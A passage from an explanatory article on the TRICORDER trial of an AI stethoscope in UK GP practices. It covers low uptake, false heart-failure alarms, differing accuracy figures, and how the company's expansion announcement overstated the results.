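Kelshiker and colleagues had foreseen some of this. If the six-month check showed poor use, they could repeat training, interview heavy and light users, move devices to other practices, or connect the DUO to the electronic records. But the trigger was the average across all practices. If a few practices make many recordings, the average can stay above five a month even when most practices make very few.

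Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia told Hinze that doctors would need a device that fits into their record systems and doesn't add to their workload. She also suggested using it mainly for higher-risk patients. The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* describes similar obstacles for other AI tools that analyse ECGs, and notes that doctors may not act on alerts even when the software is accurate.

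### False alarms in practice

About two thirds of the people the DUO flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it when they had a blood test or heart scan. These false alarms can cause needless worry and extra tests.

Imperial College London's publicity at the start of the trial, *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*, had suggested better performance, giving the software a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%. Those figures closely match the results of the 2021 London study's exploratory model, which combined two recordings. But the trial's doctors learned to take one recording, at the pulmonary position, for which the London study had found a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of about 70%.

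Even so, one in three alarms was correct, much more than the 6% that ELEFT's official accuracy implies for a group in which 2% have a low ejection fraction. The most likely reason is that doctors mostly examined patients they were already worried about, which also makes the comparison with unexamined patients unreliable. Doctors may also have followed up the most convincing alarms and ignored others, in which case the true share of false alarms was higher.

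Patient selection can't fully explain the one-third figure. For a third of alarms to be correct at ELEFT's official accuracy, about 13% of examined patients would need to have a low ejection fraction. That would be nearly 1,700 people, more than all the new heart failure diagnoses in the DUO practices. Either the software gave fewer false alarms than in its official test, or the figure depends on selective follow-up or on patients who already had a diagnosis.

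Klinglmueller reports that the Lancet paper gives a specificity above 90%, which would fit the first explanation, but a sensitivity of 20% to 40%. He could not find how the researchers determined who had each disease, so these figures may be unreliable. If the researchers counted every heart failure diagnosis, low sensitivity would be expected, because the software isn't designed to find the preserved form. Still, a device that flags fewer than half of the patients with a disease can't be used to rule it out.

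The researchers now advise doctors to use the DUO only for patients with symptoms of a heart problem, not for routine checks. This should reduce false alarms, but the device also adds less, because patients with symptoms of heart failure should have an NT-proBNP test anyway. The DUO helps these patients by speeding up the specialist review and reminding busy doctors to order the test.

### Expansion after the trial

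Plans to expand the device's use were made public before the trial's main result. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, which covered the 2025 presentation, reported a planned rollout to GP practices in Wales, South London and Sussex. The day after The Lancet published the trial, Eko Health announced that the findings had "informed expanded use" in those three areas. The company did not say how many practices were involved or how those practices would avoid the low use seen in the trial.

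Eko opened its announcement with the ratios for examined patients and left out the randomised comparison. It also quoted Peters as saying the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes". The trial did not show this. The analysis of the practices' whole population found no increase in any of the three diagnoses, and more diagnoses alone would not have shown that patients' health had improved.

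British clinicians can now buy a newer model, the CORE 500, directly from Eko Health or through Amazon. TRICORDER tested only the DUO, so its results apply to the CORE 500 indirectly at best. Eko launched the CORE 300 in October 2026, which Pennic describes as a product for sale, not a new NHS programme.

No results from Wales, South London or Sussex appear to be public as of early December 2026. Kelshiker and colleagues also planned to report costs, heart medicine prescriptions, and the number of days patients spent healthy at home, some in later papers. Those outcomes would be a better guide than the number of diagnoses to whether the stethoscope helps patients.
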